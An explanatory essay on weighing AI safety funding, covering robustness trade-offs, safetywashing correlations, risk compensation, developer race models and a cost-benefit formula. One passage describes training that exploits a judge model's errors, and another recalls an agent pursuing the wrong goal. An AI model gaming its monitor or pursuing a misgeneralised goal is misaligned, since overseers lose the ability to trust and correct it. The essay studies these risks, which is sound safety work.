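A robust system keeps working, whatever its goal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of automated surveillance, where fewer classification errors can make the surveillance more effective. Similarly, if the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin had been less robust, it would have been worse at pursuing the wrong goal.

Predictability has a similar limit. If a company can predict that an agent will break rules, it can keep the agent away from sensitive work, but a criminal can use the same prediction to pick the agent most likely to complete an attack.

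One reply is that people need robust systems to detect and correct bad goals. In a post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Hendrycks and a co-author consider an AI system trained to get high scores from a second AI system that judges its actions. If the judge wrongly approves ten harmful plans out of a million, a plan chosen at random will almost never be one of the ten. But if those ten get the highest scores, training will favour them. The training then acts like an attacker, so the judge needs the same protection as a classifier under deliberate attack.

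This reply supports spending on the robustness of monitors, judges and access controls more than on the robustness of AI products in general. It does not answer the surveillance example, because the people in charge of that system want it to do what it does. Only laws or other limits on the system's use can address that harm.

### Does robustness research add capability?

If making a system more robust also makes it more capable, spending on robustness could speed up the development of dangerous systems. The money could also be wasted on improvements that larger models would bring anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely progress on safety benchmarks follows general capability.

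They first combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and exam questions, into one capability score. This score was the weighted combination that captured the most variation between the models, about 71%. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe. For image classifiers and for calibration, they measured capability by accuracy.

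| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability or accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifying unusual natural photographs (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Answering language questions chosen to fool older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Answering questions with typos and misleading rewordings (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by another language model (TAP) | −42.8% |
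| Resisting small, deliberate changes to photographs (PGD) | −41.8% |
| Calibration error on exam questions | 20.1% |
| Brier score on exam questions | 95.5% |

Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the tests of unusual photographs and fixed language questions measured little besides capability. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave such problems for larger models to solve and work on those that persist as models grow, such as jailbreaks. But the problems left to larger models can still do harm in the meantime, so an early fix may be worth paying for.

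The two calibration results differ because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.24, while a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has an expected score of 0.09 (lower is better). A funder that judged calibration research by Brier scores across different models would mostly reward the more accurate models.

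These correlations are better evidence about whether the spending is wasted than about whether it speeds up capability. They show which properties improve along with capability, but not whether a particular robustness method makes a model more capable. To find that out, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the method. For image classifiers, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so it is unlikely to speed up capability much.

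The correlations can also change. Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier and recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change. They also warn that researchers applying for grants have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work. A funder could ask applicants to report how strongly their benchmark correlates with capability in current models.

### When safer systems get more use

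Risk compensation means using a safer technology more, or less carefully, so that part of the safety gain is lost. Suppose an agent fails on 1 in 1,000 tasks and people give it a million tasks a year. Developers cut the failure rate to 1 in 4,000, and use grows tenfold:

before: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 failures

after: 10,000,000 × 1/4,000 = 2,500 failures

If an AI agent becomes a quarter as likely to fail at each task, but people use it for ten times as many tasks, the expected number of failures is 2.5 times as high. Failures would stay level if use grew only fourfold. If people also trust the agent with more important work, the harm could rise faster than the number of failures.

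Whether the other nine million tasks add to the total harm depends on who would have done them otherwise. If people would have done them and failed on 1 in 500, they would have caused 18,000 failures, so automation cuts the total from 19,000 to 2,500. This is the main argument for replacing human drivers with safer automated ones. If nobody would have done the tasks, the 1,500 extra failures are new harm, and someone has to weigh them against the value of the extra work.

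People may also check a safer system less, which can cancel out the benefit. Suppose the original agent fails on 1 in 1,000 tasks and users catch 80% of its failures, so 1 in 5,000 tasks ends with an undetected failure. If the improved agent fails on only 1 in 4,000 tasks but users catch just 20% of its failures, the rate of undetected failures is still 1 in 5,000.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) raises this concern about software that automatically undoes an agent's mistakes. Developers who know that recovery is easy may let agents guess more often, while someone else bears the burden of the repeated corrections. The paper proposes lowering an agent's reputation score each time the system undoes its work, much as aviation programmes record near misses.

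These examples show that risk compensation can cancel a safety gain, but not that it usually does. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, risk compensation reduces but does not eliminate the benefit of most safety technologies, such as seatbelts. The group expects a stronger effect in AI, where companies may use safety gains to get ahead of their rivals.

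### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

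Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

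If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the risk of disaster for μ = 1, including two cases in which the teams have more information.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

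More teams and more enmity raise the risk in all these cases. Information also raises it, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut corners. This could be a reason not to publish forecasts of what each developer's next model will be able to do. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model of such races in which publicity reduces risk unless the race is extremely competitive and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

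In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety research can be treated as reducing how much precautions slow teams down. Halving this slowdown has the same effect as doubling μ. With enmity at 1 and no information, it lowers the risk from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. There is no risk compensation, because each team becomes safer while giving up no more speed than before.

In a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, companies can respond to a safety improvement by raising performance instead of reducing risk. Suppose a company accepts a 10% risk of disaster, and a discovery halves the risk at its current level of performance. The company could keep performance the same and face a 5% risk, or build a more powerful system that brings the risk back to 10%. The effect on risk depends on how much room companies have to raise performance.

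| Situation | Effect of safety research on total risk |
|---|---|
| Companies already build the most powerful systems they can | Risk falls |
| Companies hold back for safety, and the improvement is small | Much or all of the gain may disappear |
| Companies hold back for safety, but the improvement is large enough to take them to their performance limit | Risk falls |
| The improvement works at every level of performance, and a particular formula decides who wins | Risk can rise |

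Modeling Cooperation considers the last case very unlikely in practice. The first case oddly implies that a small safety improvement helps most when companies care little about safety. Such companies already push performance as far as they can, so they have no room to turn extra safety into extra performance. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research also raises the performance limit.

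*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how three racing labs respond when safety research becomes more productive. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when the labs develop at full speed. Producing 25% more knowledge in each month of safety research would lower the risk to 63% if the labs did not change their speed. But in the model they raise the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across several such improvements, the labs' response cancels between 26% and 34% of the risk reduction.

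Gan's model also applies to the proposal to reserve a share of resources for safety. When every lab must raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs also race faster. Adding a common limit on the pace of research lowers the risk to 4.1%. These figures depend on the assumed starting risk, but in this model safety spending reduces risk, and does so far more when companies also agree to slow down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit the pace of research.

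Support for developers can also raise risk if it pays for computing power that they can use for any purpose. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers split their computing power between safety and performance, and higher performance makes safety harder to achieve. When this effect is strong enough, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely, because performance grows faster than the ability to control it. A small subsidy to one developer can raise or lower the risk, but a very large one lowers it because the developer gets far enough ahead to be careful without losing its lead.

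Some evidence suggests that people behave as race models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's previous move. These results from a laboratory game may not apply to companies, which have boards, regulators and reputations to protect.

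### Comparing two projects

A funder can compare projects with a rough estimate of the harm each would prevent:

yearly benefit = R × f × p × (1 − a)

R is the expected yearly harm from the risk the project affects, f is the fraction of that harm the project would prevent if it worked, p is the chance that it works, and a is the chance that someone else would have done the same work anyway. The table applies the formula to two invented projects that cost the same, and all the inputs are assumptions.

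| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop coding agents from damaging their users' data | Publish tools that stop agents in tests from reaching outside systems |
| Yearly harm from the risk (R) | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Reduction if the project works (f) | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that it works (p) | 80% | 25% |
| Chance that it would happen anyway (a) | 90% | 20% |
| Expected yearly benefit | $16 million | $20 million |

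Project A addresses twice as much harm as Project B and is more than three times as likely to work. Project B still comes out slightly ahead because customers already pay companies to protect their data, which makes it 90% likely that someone else would do A's work. If that chance were 80%, A's benefit would double to $32 million and A would come out well ahead. ARIA made a similar judgement when it cancelled an £18 million award because it expected much of the work to happen without its funding.

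Without the funding, the same work would often still happen later. If companies would have built Project B's tools two years later, the funder should count only the benefits from those two years.

The estimate should also allow for changes in behaviour. If developers respond to Project B's tools by running riskier tests, and this cancels 30% of the gain, the project's benefit falls to $14 million, below Project A's. A project can even do net harm if it leads to enough extra use.

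Hendrycks and a co-author use a simpler version of this comparison, rating research areas from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability. They give adversarial robustness three for importance, two for tractability and one for neglect, because many researchers already work on it. Within the area, they consider work on large systems and unfamiliar attacks more neglected. By this reasoning, another attempt at the CIFAR-10 record would probably add less than a way to defend agents against attacks nobody has specified in advance.

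Catastrophic risks make the comparison much less certain. Suppose Project B's tools would also prevent 20% of the harm from an accident that would cost $1 trillion. If such an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, it adds $1 billion to R, and the project's yearly benefit rises from $20 million to $60 million. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the benefit rises by only $400,000. Nobody can determine the right probability by counting past accidents, so two careful funders could agree on everything else about the project and still disagree about whether to fund it.
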